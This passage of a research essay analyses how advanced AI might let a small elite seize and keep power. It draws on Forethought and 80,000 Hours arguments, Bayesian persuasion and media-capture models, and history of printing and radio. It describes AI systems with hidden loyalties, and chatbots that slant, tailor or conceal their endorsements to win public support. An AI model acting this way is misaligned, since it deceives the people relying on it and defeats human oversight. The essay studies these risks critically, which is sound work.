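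Several companies currently compete at the front, which is an obvious reason to doubt the first condition. Forethought reports some evidence for this doubt. The AI models that cost the most to train came from four groups between 2000 and 2020, and from more than twenty since then. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was also falling by a factor of three each year. At constant chip prices, a model that took $900 million of computing to train would take $300 million a year later and $100 million the year after. But the cost of staying in front was rising by a factor of 2.5 a year, which would take the leader from $900 million to about $5.6 billion over the same two years. Forethought expects this rising cost to outweigh the falling cost of matching the leader's earlier models, and the number of leading projects to shrink, perhaps because a government merges them.

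Open-weight models spread capability even more widely. If the best of them stay about four months behind the best closed models and progress continues at its recent pace, everyone else would be only slightly worse equipped than the elite, and such a small advantage in software would probably not be enough to conquer a country.

The reply depends on what happens once AI systems fully take over AI research. Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson of a 40% chance that better software alone would then produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months. Three years is roughly the time between the releases of GPT-2, a weak early language model, and ChatGPT, so at that pace the same four-month lag could leave the public with something like GPT-2 while the leader had something like ChatGPT. The estimate is one researcher's judgement about an unprecedented event, and it leaves a 60%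 chance of slower software progress. Opponents with open weights would also need computers to run them, and an opponent who can run ten thousand copies of a model is badly outnumbered by a company that can run ten million.

Competition between developers protects people better against a rogue company than against a rogue president. Five rival firms could check one another's systems for hidden loyalties, but their rivalry would not restrain a president if all five sold him systems that put his orders above the law. That is why Forethought thinks the danger is much greater with a single project but still serious with several.

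### Wealth, and what people are able to know

Besides coups, 80,000 Hours describes how great wealth and interference with what people know can concentrate power. Large undertakings have always needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. An employer of that size has to convince its staff that its work is at least acceptable. A company with an AI workforce would have fewer people to convince.

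Such a company might also outgrow the rest of the world economy. No company today earns even 1% of the world's income. If one reached 1% and then grew by 50% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would have half of the total after about twelve years and 99% after about twenty-five. These growth rates are invented. 80,000 Hours takes the general possibility seriously but calls it speculative and subject to many complications.

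One complication is that rulers with advanced AI would still depend on physical supply chains. AI runs on chips, and the factories that make them need ore, water, electricity and parts from dozens of countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan. An elite that took over the US government would own neither company. As its demand grew, its suppliers could raise their prices or refuse to sell, and some of the new wealth from AI would go to them.

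The elite might respond by automating physical work too. Forethought quotes an estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Automating this work would still take considerable technical progress and a lot of construction, which people would notice. Supply chains therefore look like a serious obstacle to taking over the world economy, but they are a much weaker obstacle to staying in office, because a ruler whose data centres are already full of chips can run them for years.

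Interfering with what people can know helps a group gain power through both force and money, and it needn't be deliberate. 80,000 Hours lists secrecy about what the best systems can do, and events that move too fast for anyone without such systems to follow. Bias in AI advisers could be an accident of training that nobody checked for. Lobbyists could prepare a separate campaign for each member of Congress and offer superhuman help at the next election. How well such persuasion would work is uncertain, and 80,000 Hours considers this the least studied part of its account. It doubts that interference alone would lead to extreme concentration of power.

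However, the three processes could feed one another. Imagine a company that grows rich from AI and pays for the campaigns of friendly politicians. Those politicians give it government contracts and let it keep its systems secret. The public learns about the company partly through the company's own AI assistant, and sees no reason to object when the company buys its largest rival. The company is now richer, and if its leaders ever tried to seize power outright, they would face fewer informed opponents and could call on more officials who owed them favours.

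The same connections give opponents several places to intervene. A court that forces the company to publish how its assistant works may alert voters, who may then elect people willing to block the merger. 80,000 Hours notes that most powerful people today, like nearly everyone else, would lose from extreme concentration of power and so have good reason to resist it. Whether they resist in time depends on whether they can tell what is happening, so interfering with what people know matters more than its modest direct effect suggests.

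### Losing influence without a plotter

Two works from 2025 reach a similar conclusion but don't assume that anyone conspires to seize power. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil. A government funded by oil has less need for educated, healthy and contented taxpayers, and many oil states have neglected their citizens as a result. If AI produces most of a country's income, the government and companies have a similarly weak incentive to invest in people. In selectorate terms, the winning coalition (W) shrinks because the money no longer comes from the public. 80,000 Hours makes the same argument and adds that elections might continue but happen too rarely to matter when everything else changes so quickly.

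*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the economy, the state and culture have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without human participation. Firms needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needed people to make it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles one at a time, each decision to replace people may look sensible, yet the systems may drift away from what people want. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to defend their influence in the others, since a population without economic power has less say over the laws that might restore it.

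The objections to the coup scenario do little to weaken these accounts. Slow adoption only delays the process, and rival developers may even speed it up through the competitive pressure that Ball describes.

A better objection is that people can have political influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments try hard to please them because they vote. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it remained a democracy. But pensioners have working children, and the workers who fund their pensions expect to become pensioners too. The officials who count their votes and the police who would have to suppress them are also human. No country has tried democracy when almost no one's work was needed, so the comparison with pensioners is encouraging but not decisive.

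Drago and Laine's account supports the claim about a narrow elite more than Kulveit and colleagues' does. The process Drago and Laine describe leaves power with whoever owns or taxes the AI, which could be very few people, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account even the richest owners might lose control along with everyone else.

### Whether such rule would last

Tyrannies have usually ended because the tyrant died, his heirs quarrelled, his guards changed sides, his subjects stopped work or a foreign army arrived. Advanced AI could reduce most of these threats. 80,000 Hours observes that strikes have no effect when people's labour has no value, and that a government run by AI might preserve a dictator's values after his death. A regime that dominated the whole world would face no foreign army that could remove it.

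In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman concluded that a digital institution designed to preserve its founders' goals could probably pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Human institutions drift because new people join them and interpret old rules in new ways. A digital institution could store a detailed record of its founders' goals, keep many copies in different places and correct errors by comparing them. When a new question came up, it could restart an early version of itself and ask what that version would have decided.

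An institution could use a superintelligent AI to preserve its founders' goals permanently, but only under demanding conditions. The AI must pursue the goals its founders gave it, which nobody yet knows how to ensure for a superintelligence. No rival can be strong enough to overthrow the institution, so a coup in one country would not be enough. The founders must also want permanence. A ruler might reasonably hesitate to make his current views permanent, and a group of rulers would have to agree on what to preserve.

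A regime that met all these conditions would have much less use for propaganda. If its subjects could neither strike nor rebel, their opinions would not threaten it. 80,000 Hours suggests that leaders who were certain of keeping power forever would no longer have a rational motive to restrict speech or torture dissidents, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. An elite would gain most from controlling public opinion while it was still rising to power and needed soldiers to follow orders, judges to look away and voters to stay at home.

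## Formal models of how an elite controls public opinion

Economists have modelled how an elite that still needs public support might win it. Their models simplify politics drastically. The examples below use invented policies and sums of money to show how the formulas work.

### A gatekeeper whose bias everyone knows

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a speaker can often persuade even a perfectly rational listener who knows that the speaker chose the evidence for his own benefit. In their example, a prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report every result honestly to a judge. The same math applies to a company that runs a country's only chatbot.

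Suppose the company wants the public to support everything the government proposes. Citizens think any given policy has a 0.3 probability of being good, and they support a policy if that probability reaches 0.5. The company knows which policies are good. It announces that its chatbot will endorse every good policy and three in seven of the bad ones, and it sticks to this rule.

Out of 100 policies, 30 are good and 70 are bad, so the chatbot endorses the 30 good ones and 30 bad ones. A citizen who hears an endorsement knows that half of endorsed policies are good, so her belief that this policy is good rises to 0.5 and she supports it. If the chatbot withholds its endorsement, she knows that the policy is bad. The public therefore supports 60 of the 100 policies, although everyone knows that only 30 are good and knows exactly how the chatbot is biased.

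| The chatbot's rule | Policies the public supports, out of 100 | Policies the public judges correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse nothing | 0 | 70 |
| Endorse only good policies | 30 | 100 |
| Endorse good policies and three in seven bad ones | 60 | 70 |
| Endorse everything | 0 | 70 |

The company can't get citizens to accept more than 60 policies. If it endorsed one more bad policy, only 30 of the 61 endorsed policies would be good, just under half, and citizens would stop acting on its endorsements. More generally, a rational person's possible beliefs after hearing the evidence must average to the belief she started with. Here that average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The company can raise her belief in some cases only by lowering it in others, and it loses nothing by lowering it to zero, because she would have rejected those policies anyway.

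If citizens start with belief μ and need belief t before they support a policy, the most support the company can win is μ/t. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method is to plot the sender's payoff against the listener's belief, then draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below that plot. The height of the curve at the listener's starting belief is the highest payoff the sender can expect. In this example, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as belief goes from 0 to 0.5, so its height at the starting belief of 0.3 is 0.6.

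The public also gains nothing, because it judges 70 policies correctly, the same number as if the chatbot had never mentioned politics.

The 60% limit depends on how citizens reason and not on the company's skill, so a superintelligence would face it too. Kamenica and Gentzkow also showed that a sender who can't commit to a rule never gains more than one who can. Cheaper AI doesn't raise the limit, since the basic model already treats information as free to produce. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extended the method to senders who have to pay to produce information.

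AI could help the company more by tailoring its answers. Suppose half the citizens support a policy if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good, and the other half require 75%. With a single public rule, the company does best by satisfying the stricter half: it endorses the 30 good policies and 10 bad ones, and everyone supports all 40. A chatbot that had learned each user's threshold could endorse 60 policies to the easier half and 40 to the stricter half, so citizens would support 50 policies on average.

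This advantage disappears if people compare answers. If the chatbot endorses a policy to one neighbour but not the other, both can work out that the policy is bad, because the chatbot endorses good policies to everyone.

### What a rival source changes

If an opposition party that wants the public to reject every policy runs a second chatbot, the company's 60% rule stops working. The company's endorsement leaves citizens exactly 50% confident that a policy is good, so the opposition needs to raise only a slight, well-founded doubt to bring most of them below that level. The company then has to respond with stronger evidence about the policies that are good.

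Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, worked out how such a contest ends. The company has no reason to reveal more if citizens are certain that a policy is bad, or if they already put the probability that it is good at 0.5 or higher. The opposition has no reason to reveal more if citizens put that probability below 0.5, or if they are certain that the policy is good. Both sides can therefore stop only when citizens are certain whether the policy is good or bad. The public ends up supporting the 30 good policies and rejecting the 70 bad ones.

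This formal argument that competing sources protect the public assumes that the sources want opposite things. If a second company also wanted the government's policies to pass, both could follow the 60% rule and neither would gain by revealing more. Full disclosure would also be a possible outcome, since neither company could take back what the other had revealed, but Gentzkow and Kamenica admit that this prediction is unappealing when every sender would rather reveal less. Ten chatbots may therefore protect the public no better than one if their owners all depend on the same minister.

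The result also requires that every source be able to discover and reveal anything, including facts about its rival's evidence. An opposition party without access to the ministry's files can't do that. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that the effect of competition is "ambiguous in general", and identified what sources must be able to reveal for competition never to leave the public less informed than collusion would.

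Another condition is that the public takes in all information without effort, so one source can add to what people know but can't drown out another. AI threatens this condition because a company that can produce ten thousand plausible pages overnight could make a true report hard to find instead of refuting it.

Laboratory results partly match the theory. In the experiment in *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), adding a second sender increased the total information revealed and left receivers better off, but the senders still didn't reveal everything. Competition for customers can help even when sources don't have opposite aims. In the model in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), senders compete for one receiver by revealing how good their own proposals are. Each sender reveals more as the number of senders grows, but they reveal everything only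 in the limit of infinitely many senders, and a country with three or four chatbots is far from that limit.

### The price of silencing every outlet

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models when a ruler who faces many news outlets can afford to pay them to keep quiet. In the model, she is either good or bad, and voters can't tell which before the election. If she is bad, the outlets may all come across proof. They can print only what they can prove, so she can buy their silence but can't plant false stories. The bribe might be cash, which Alberto Fujimori's government in Peru reputedly paid, or a regulation that favours an owner's other businesses.

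Suppose there are five outlets and a story is worth $10 million in sales and advertising, split equally among the outlets that print it. Each would earn $2 million if all five printed it. But if the other four take the incumbent's money to keep quiet, the fifth can print the story alone and collect the whole $10 million. Every outlet is in this position, so the incumbent has to pay each one $10 million, as if it were the only outlet in the country.

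Bribing outlet owners costs an incumbent more than the owners receive, because she has to get around the laws against bribery. If each owner must receive $10 million to stay silent, and each $1 of benefit costs her $2, she pays $20 million per outlet. An incumbent who values re-election at $100 million can therefore silence five outlets, but not six, which would cost $120 million. If she only had to replace each outlet's share of a combined $10 million, the total would be $20 million however many outlets there were.

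Let n be the number of outlets, a the value of the story to an outlet that prints it alone, τ the cost to the incumbent of giving an outlet $1 of benefit, and r the value to her of staying in office. Silencing all the outlets costs her nτa, so she captures the media if n ≤ r/(τa), and otherwise they stay free. Besley and Prat assume that a single honest outlet informs every voter, so she never buys only some of them.

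Some crude evidence fits the model. State ownership should make an outlet easier to influence, and Besley and Prat found in a comparison of 88 countries that heads of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large share of the leading newspapers, and 5.2 years elsewhere. But they warn against reading the comparison as cause and effect. Rulers who stay in office longer also have more time to acquire newspapers.

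AI could make media capture harder by making it cheaper to start an outlet. In Besley and Prat's model with free entry, lower entry costs brought in more outlets and protected the public. In another version, outlets choose how much to spend on investigation, and the incumbent has to pay only those good enough to find the proof. AI-written newsletters with no reporters would therefore not increase what the incumbent has to pay.

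AI intermediaries could make capture much cheaper. If nearly everyone gets the news from two assistants, the incumbent might need to buy only those two, for $40 million at the same prices, even if two hundred newspapers print the story. A government can also reward an AI company with ordinary-looking contracts or data-centre permits, which lowers τ. r rises if the incumbent expects AI to keep her in office for decades after the next election.

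### Why an elite might want a divided public

An elite that plans to govern for years also has to consider which opinions it will need the public to hold later. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models an elite that wants one of two policies in each period, depending on circumstances it can't foresee. It needs at least half the public to support that policy. Opinion stays where it is unless the elite spends resources to move it, and each extra point takes more than the last.

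Suppose getting its way is worth $40 million a year to the elite. Moving opinion by 10 points costs $10 million, and moving it by 20 points costs $40 million. This year the elite wants free trade and 70% of the public agrees, but there is an even chance that it will want tariffs next year. If it does nothing now and then changes its mind, it must either spend $40 million to move opinion by 20 points or give up a policy worth $40 million. Doing nothing therefore has an expected cost of $20 million.

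The elite could instead spend about $4 million now to reduce support for free trade from 70% to 63%. Free trade would still have its majority, but switching to tariffs next year would cost only about $18 million, or $9 million on average. Adding the $4 million spent now brings the average total to about $13 million. The elite saves money by undermining support for a policy it currently wants.

Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this position leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split, where it can get either policy with almost no effort. Polarisation here means only that the public is evenly divided, and the two halves needn't dislike each other.

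If AI made persuasion four times cheaper, moving opinion by 40 points would cost $40 million. At the old prices, the elite would not have tried to change a public that was 90% in favour of free trade, because reducing such a large majority would have cost more than it saved. At the new prices, it would lower support to about 77%. Kunievsky proves that cheaper persuasion speeds up the movement, but the proof holds the value of future opinion fixed, even though future persuasion would be cheaper too. The numerical solutions allow for this, and in them elites with cheaper persuasion still intervene more widely and move opinion faster. Better forecasting can have the opposite effect, because an elite that is nearly sure it will still want free trade next year has little reason to pay for flexibility.

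When two rival elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies, an evenly split public is dangerous for whoever is in office, because the other side can easily win a majority. Today's rulers may therefore prefer a position Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock", a majority large enough that their rivals won't bother to overturn it. At the original prices that means 70% support, since the rivals would have to spend $40 million to gain $40 million. The two semi-locks lie at ½ ± Δ, where Δ is the distance at which the cost of moving opinion equals the value of the policy, or c(Δ) = H. Building such a majority also makes it harder for the rulers to change their own minds.

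Making persuasion four times cheaper moves these positions out to 90% and 10%. If moving opinion by 50 points cost less than $40 million, even a unanimous majority would not be safe. In the numerical solutions, rivals with very cheap persuasion stop trying to lock opinion in and push the public towards an even split, as a single elite would. Rivalry between elites can therefore preserve broad agreement while persuasion is expensive, but AI may remove that effect by making persuasion cheaper.

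No one has shown that a real elite has followed this strategy. An evenly divided electorate isn't evidence of it, because two parties competing for votes can divide the electorate evenly without intending to. The argument applies only to an elite that still needs majority support.

### Testing the assumptions

In a review of work on Bayesian persuasion, Kamenica (2019) describes the listeners as people who "understand how information is generated". Most chatbot users don't, because they can't see the system prompt. If citizens wrongly believed that the chatbot endorsed only good policies, the company could endorse all 100 and win support for them all, at least until the bad ones started to go wrong. If citizens suspected that it endorsed everything, they would ignore it and support none. Secrecy can therefore win support for far more than 60% of the policies or far less, depending on how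 much citizens trust the chatbot. Years of honesty on minor matters would make a chatbot especially useful for deceiving people about a major one.

The voters in Besley and Prat's model also reason correctly about what they hear, but the citizens in Kunievsky's model don't reason at all, and their opinions change whenever the elite pays to change them. Experiments are needed to measure how much AI-written messages change people's opinions.

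The models also differ on whether people can turn to another source. In the lone gatekeeper model, they can't. If they could, a slightly more honest rival would give them a good reason to leave, since under the 60% rule their judgements are no better than if the gatekeeper had said nothing. But many people use a chatbot mainly for things like recipes and tax forms, and they may not look for another one just to ask about politics. If a fifth of the public switched to an honest source, the company could still win 80% support for a bad policy by endorsing it. To defeat the policy, more than half the public would have to switch, or those who did would have to convince their friends. Besley and Prat go to the opposite extreme and assume that one free outlet is enough to inform everyone.

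All three models treat an elite as a single decision-maker, including each of the rival elites in Kunievsky's model. But twelve people in control of a superintelligence might disagree about a war, or about which of them should succeed the leader. If two of them wanted opposite things and both could publish evidence, they would be in the same position as the company and the opposition party, and the public would learn a great deal.

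Besley and Prat's reasoning about outlets also applies to the elite's employees. If any employee could sell the story of a slanted chatbot for $10 million, the elite would have to pay every employee who knew at least that much to stay silent. Buying the silence of 200 engineers would cost at least $2 billion. If AI did the engineers' work and only two people knew, the minimum would fall to $20 million.

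## Historical evidence on religious control of texts

In western Europe before printing, the Catholic Church came closer than most institutions to being the lone gatekeeper described in the formal models. Clergy controlled much of the copying of the Bible, read it aloud in Latin and decided what it meant. Ham writes in *Kindling for the Reformation* that most people had heard only the extracts their priests chose, and that few understood what they heard. Kings also relied on the clergy's authority, because subjects obeyed more readily if they believed God had approved their ruler.

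Some writers think AI could put people back in the position of those parishioners. The comparison involves control over the copying of texts, the language needed to read them, their interpretation, and legitimacy, which is the public's belief that a ruler has a right to rule. A small group can control some of these without controlling the others, as often happened in the religious cases.

### Writers who compare AI with a priesthood

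In *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari gives the best-known version of the argument that people who interpret shared stories have great influence. He argues that power "always stems from cooperation between large numbers of humans", and that strangers can cooperate on that scale because they know the same stories, such as those in the Bible. In published notes on the book, Wink (2025) summarises its account of how interpreters kept returning. Rabbis' readings of the Hebrew scriptures came to matter more than the scriptures themselves. Christians wanted direct access to God but built a church that interpreted their books, and the Protestants who rejected that church soon had interpreters of their own.

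Harari applied the idea to AI at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. According to Boston Global Forum's *Yuval Noah Harari at WEF Davos 2026* (2026), his central claim was that systems better than people at producing stories and arguments could reshape the shared language that holds institutions together. He used Judaism as one of his examples. The Christian Post quotes him as saying that it gives ultimate authority to words in books, and that an AI, unlike any human, can remember all those books. He asked what would happen to such a religion when "the greatest expert on the holy book is an AI".

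An essay in Public Discourse replies that Judaism also consists of interpretation, law, memory and community. That is a fair answer to the claim that knowing the words is enough, since a rabbi's ruling has authority partly because a community has accepted him. But a community can also gradually accept a chatbot as an adviser, perhaps by asking it questions that seem too trivial to bother the rabbi with.

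In *Genesis*, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the technologists Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie worry less about who owns the texts than about whether anyone can follow the reasoning. If people cannot understand how AI reaches its conclusions, they warn in a passage that Publishers Weekly quotes, the result might be "a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". Berkowitz (2023) reports in *The New Human-Machine World* that Kissinger and Schmidt had earlier joined Daniel Huttenlocher in comparing ChatGPT's likely effect on human thought with that of printing. The two comparisons suggest different outcomes, because printing weakened the old religious authority, an effect that economists have tried to measure.

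### How printing broke a monopoly on copying

Johann Gutenberg invented his press in Mainz in about 1450, and the Church was one of its biggest early customers, ordering indulgences, prayer books and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Together with cheaper paper and better ink, the press cut the price of books by around 85%. Martin Luther began his protest in 1517, and within about three years his 30 publications had sold more than 300,000 copies. Reformers' pamphlets were usually about eight pages long, easy to hide and to read aloud to people who couldn't read. Transport was expensive and there was no copyright, so printers in other towns reprinted the pamphlets.

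*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) tests whether cities that had a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. A simple comparison suggests they were less likely to do so. But printers favoured large towns and the seats of bishops, and those places tended to stay Catholic for other reasons. Rubin first adjusted for a city's size, location and political status, and for whether it had a university or a bishop.

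Rubin then tried to account for differences between cities that he couldn't observe, such as literacy before printing arrived. Gutenberg's associates kept the recipe for metal type secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles. Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it had a press, then used those predictions, rather than the actual locations of presses, to compare religion across cities. The method works if distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only through printing.

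| By the year | Extra chance of being Protestant, after adjusting for known differences | The same, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear effect | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

Rubin thinks the second set of estimates is larger because places full of literate churchmen attracted printers and also resisted Luther, so an ordinary comparison understates the effect of the press. That is plausible, but the estimates depend heavily on the distance assumption, which is open to question because Mainz is in Germany, where the Reformation also began. Rubin does allow for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where the reformers were based. With another statistical method, he found weaker results and no clear effect by 1600. The published version, Rubin (2014), puts the effect at 29 points or more by 1600. There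 is good evidence that early printing helped the Reformation spread, but much weaker evidence of how much it helped.

The number of printers in a town mattered, as well as whether it had one at all. *Media, markets and institutional change* found that towns with more competing printers in 1517 went on to produce more Protestant material. A later paper from the same research project, Dittmar and Seabold's *New media and competition*, studied what European printers produced and how many rivals they had. The project's database covers 114,483 books and pamphlets printed between 1457 and 1600, according to LSE.

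A town already eager for reform might have attracted more printers, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Dittmar and Seabold looked at what happened after printers died, since a death changes the competition in a town for reasons usually unrelated to its religion. The relationship held, and it was strongest where city governments had the least legal independence from feudal lords, as one would expect if a lord found it harder to pressure several printers than one.

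Pettegree and Hall accept that books played a crucial part in Luther's early success, but they doubt that the German pattern applies to the rest of Europe.

### What censors could still do

After the Church lost control of copying, it could still control a book by examining it before publication or prohibiting it afterwards, a distinction made in Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books*. In the sixteenth century, the Church began to issue the Index of Forbidden Books to prohibit works. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert point out in *Freedom of the Press?* that the Index listed Protestants and any other author whose ideas the Church thought contrary to its doctrine.

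A ban on books needed a government willing to enforce it. Venice had one of Europe's great printing industries, and its printers faced very little censorship until 1547, when a sudden change in the European balance of power brought the republic closer to the pope, according to Comino, Galasso and Graziano in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*. Even a determined government couldn't control every press. According to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* exhibition, forbidden books circulated secretly or came from printers abroad, while licensed publishers could sell to the whole Catholic market. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp printed more than forty editions of one approved prayer book.

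The Index may have done more damage by preventing books from being written than by banning existing ones. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, collected data on members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. In their model, scholars choose between orthodox work and work that might offend the Church. Censorship makes existing offending ideas harder to find, so later scholars have less to build on, and it makes such work a worse career choice. They estimate that censorship reduced the average scholar's publications in Italy by 43%, and that about half of this loss came from the shift towards orthodox work.

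The 43% figure comes from comparing the real Italy with a simulated one that had no censorship, so it is only reliable if the model is roughly right. Italy had other troubles in those centuries, including plague and the movement of trade to the Atlantic, and a model can't fully separate their effects from those of censorship. Another finding depends less on the model. When censorship began, banned authors were better scholars than those the Church left alone, but both this gap and the intensity of censorship shrank over time. A short list of banned books is therefore poor evidence that censorship is mild, because the ablest dissenters may have moved to safer subjects. The same caution applies to a chatbot whose filter rarely blocks anything.

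Becker and colleagues (2022) conclude that the Church achieved its primary aim but lost creative minds, and they call censorship a "mixed blessing" for the Church. An elite that wanted both scientific progress and obedience would face the same trade-off, at least while it still needed human scientists. If AI did the research, the elite would lose much less by silencing the scientists.

### Why the sultans waited

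The Ottoman Empire adopted new military technology quickly but took almost three centuries to permit printing in Arabic script. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012), in *The political economy of mass printing*, attribute the difference to the sultan's reliance on religious authorities for much of his legitimacy. The standing of these authorities depended partly on their control of religious learning, which cheap books might threaten in a way that cannon didn't.

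*Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2011) argues that the Ottomans permitted printing once sources of legitimacy other than religious scholars had emerged. Invented figures can illustrate the paper's general model. Suppose printing would bring a sultan 2 million coins a year in extra taxes, but if his religious scholars lost their influence, he would have to spend 5 million more on soldiers and tax collectors to get the same obedience. He bans the press, although it would make his subjects richer. If other people later begin to vouch for him, and losing the scholars' support would cost only 1 million, he allows it. In Europe, relations between rulers and the Church had weakened more than a century before Gutenberg, so kings had little reason to protect the Church from the press.

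Ottoman policy fits this account fairly well. Jewish printers had worked in Constantinople since the late 1400s, and their Hebrew books did not threaten the sultan's scholars. When Ahmet III approved a Muslim-run press in the eighteenth century, he limited it to secular works and left the Quran to copyists, according to *Pluralism's Imprint* in the magazine Khabar Keslan. But the article also reports that he did this partly to appease calligraphers, who feared for their living. Readers may also have preferred manuscripts. The Ottoman case alone doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

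If the legitimacy explanation is right, a government would probably accept some uses of AI and restrict others. It could eagerly automate its army and tax office while tightly restricting what chatbots may tell the public about its right to rule.

### What replaced the old gatekeepers

After cheap printing arrived, control of religious teaching in many towns passed from the Church to preachers who answered to the local government, rather than to ordinary readers. Reformers used woodcut sheets full of insults to the pope to reach people who couldn't read, and pedlars called out the titles to attract buyers. Rubin also writes that in many cities the council or prince welcomed reforming preachers as allies against the Church. The councils of Strasbourg and Ulm brought in sympathetic preachers themselves. Once a town had accepted the Reformation, it generally stripped the clergy of their privileges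 and confiscated or destroyed the Church's wealth.

Printing also spread ideas that gatekeepers should have stopped. In the 1480s the German inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published the *Hammer of Witches*, a manual for finding and prosecuting witches, who he thought were part of a satanic plot against humanity. He falsely presented his views as the Church's position, according to Shortform, and the witch hunts that followed killed tens of thousands of people. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* reports that Harari cites the episode to argue against what he calls the naive view of information, the belief that more information corrects errors. In an interview transcript posted by Coconote, Harari says that for almost 200 years the main effects of print in Europe were religious wars and witch hunts.

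That claim is too strong, because the same two centuries also brought vernacular Bibles, wider literacy and cheap textbooks. Wink's notes on *Nexus* make the more careful claim that print sped up both science and witch-hunting without causing either. Timing alone also can't separate the effect of printed manuals from the effects of war, bad harvests and weak courts, so this is weaker evidence than Rubin's comparison of cities. It still counts against the assumption that people would be well informed if nobody controlled what they read. Widespread falsehood can even help an elite, because frightened people may ask for a gatekeeper.

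### How far the comparison applies to AI

The comparison is most convincing for interpretation. The tenant who wants to know about the rent cap could read the city's housing statistics herself, but if she asks a chatbot, she relies on its reading of them, much as a parishioner relied on the priest's reading of scripture. The comparison is weaker for language, because chatbots can put a statute or a medical paper into plain words for anyone who asks, which makes them more like a vernacular Bible than a Latin mass. The tenant gets the full benefit only if she sometimes checks the chatbot's answers against their sources.

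The freedom to copy an open-weight model protects people less than the freedom to copy texts did in the sixteenth century, because people could read the texts they copied, but nobody can find out a model's slant by reading its file.

AI could lend a ruler legitimacy only if the public thought it was independent of him. The sultan's scholars were useful to him because believers respected their learning. A chatbot that everyone knew the ruler controlled would persuade few people that he deserved to rule.

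A priest usually spoke to his whole congregation at once, so if he changed his teaching, everyone heard it and could argue about it afterwards. A chatbot answers each person separately, so two neighbours may not realise that it has told them different things. The closest medieval equivalent was confession, which was also private and let the priest fit his advice to the sinner. But no one could listen to every confession in the country and adjust the advice the next day, as the operator of a chatbot could.

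Books are also hard to take back once they have spread, because censors had to find every copy of a forbidden pamphlet that had reached a thousand houses. When a company changes a chatbot that runs on its own computers, nobody outside the company can consult the previous version. Readers who saved its old answers could prove that something had changed, but few people keep such records.

In 2023 Harari named another difference between the printing press and AI. PolitiFact quotes him as saying that the press "did not create a single new page", whereas an AI can write a new Bible. This slightly understates the role of early printers, since many were scholars who edited what they printed. But each could work on only a few books at a time, and a king who wanted a new theology had to find theologians willing to write it.

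The Church's reliance on a large clergy may be the most relevant evidence on whether an AI could serve a narrow elite. The Church needed many thousands of educated people to copy texts, teach and preach, and it couldn't make them all agree. Luther was a friar and a professor of theology, and most of the preachers who spread his message already held Church posts, so they could attack the Church from its own pulpits. A million copies of one AI model would not include a dissenter by chance, and if one version began to give unwelcome answers, the company running it could retrain it or switch it off. Dissent would have to come from the company's engineers, who are far fewer than the clergy were, or from outside the company.

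Most medieval parishioners couldn't easily choose a different church, but people outside the elite who distrust a chatbot's answer can open a rival's chatbot or a newspaper within seconds, provided that someone independent still runs one.

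## Historical evidence on states, media owners and mass opinion

The medieval Church needed a priest in every parish to repeat its message, but from the 1920s a government could reach millions of homes from one radio studio. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) quotes Hitler's propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, calling radio "the most important instrument of mass influence that exists anywhere". Radio was part of Goebbels's job, which may have biased his view. Economists have since tried to measure how much radio, television and schoolbooks actually influenced people.

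### Using uneven radio reception

Comparing people who listened to a station with people who didn't is a poor way to measure its influence. People who already like the government are more likely to tune in to its station, so they would look persuaded even if the broadcasts had no effect. Comparing towns near a transmitter with towns far away is not much better, because governments choose where to build transmitters.

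A natural experiment avoids this problem by treating an accident of history or geography as if it were random assignment. For example, two villages in the same district may be equally high and both 30 kilometres from a transmitter, but a hill blocks the signal to one of them for reasons unrelated to politics. If a researcher finds a hundred such pairs, and the villages with reception give the government 5 percentage points more of the vote on average, the broadcasts are the most likely explanation.

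Real villages differ in more than reception, so researchers use engineers' software to predict signal strength in each village, then adjust statistically for altitude and distance from the transmitter. They also check that reception is unrelated to things the broadcasts couldn't have changed, such as a village's distance from a main road.

This method measures what one station adds where people also have neighbours, newspapers and perhaps other stations, not what would happen if a single group controlled all of them.

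### German radio before and after January 1933

In early 1933, control of German radio passed within weeks from a government that opposed the Nazis to one that Hitler led. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares voting in areas with better and worse radio access before and after the change.

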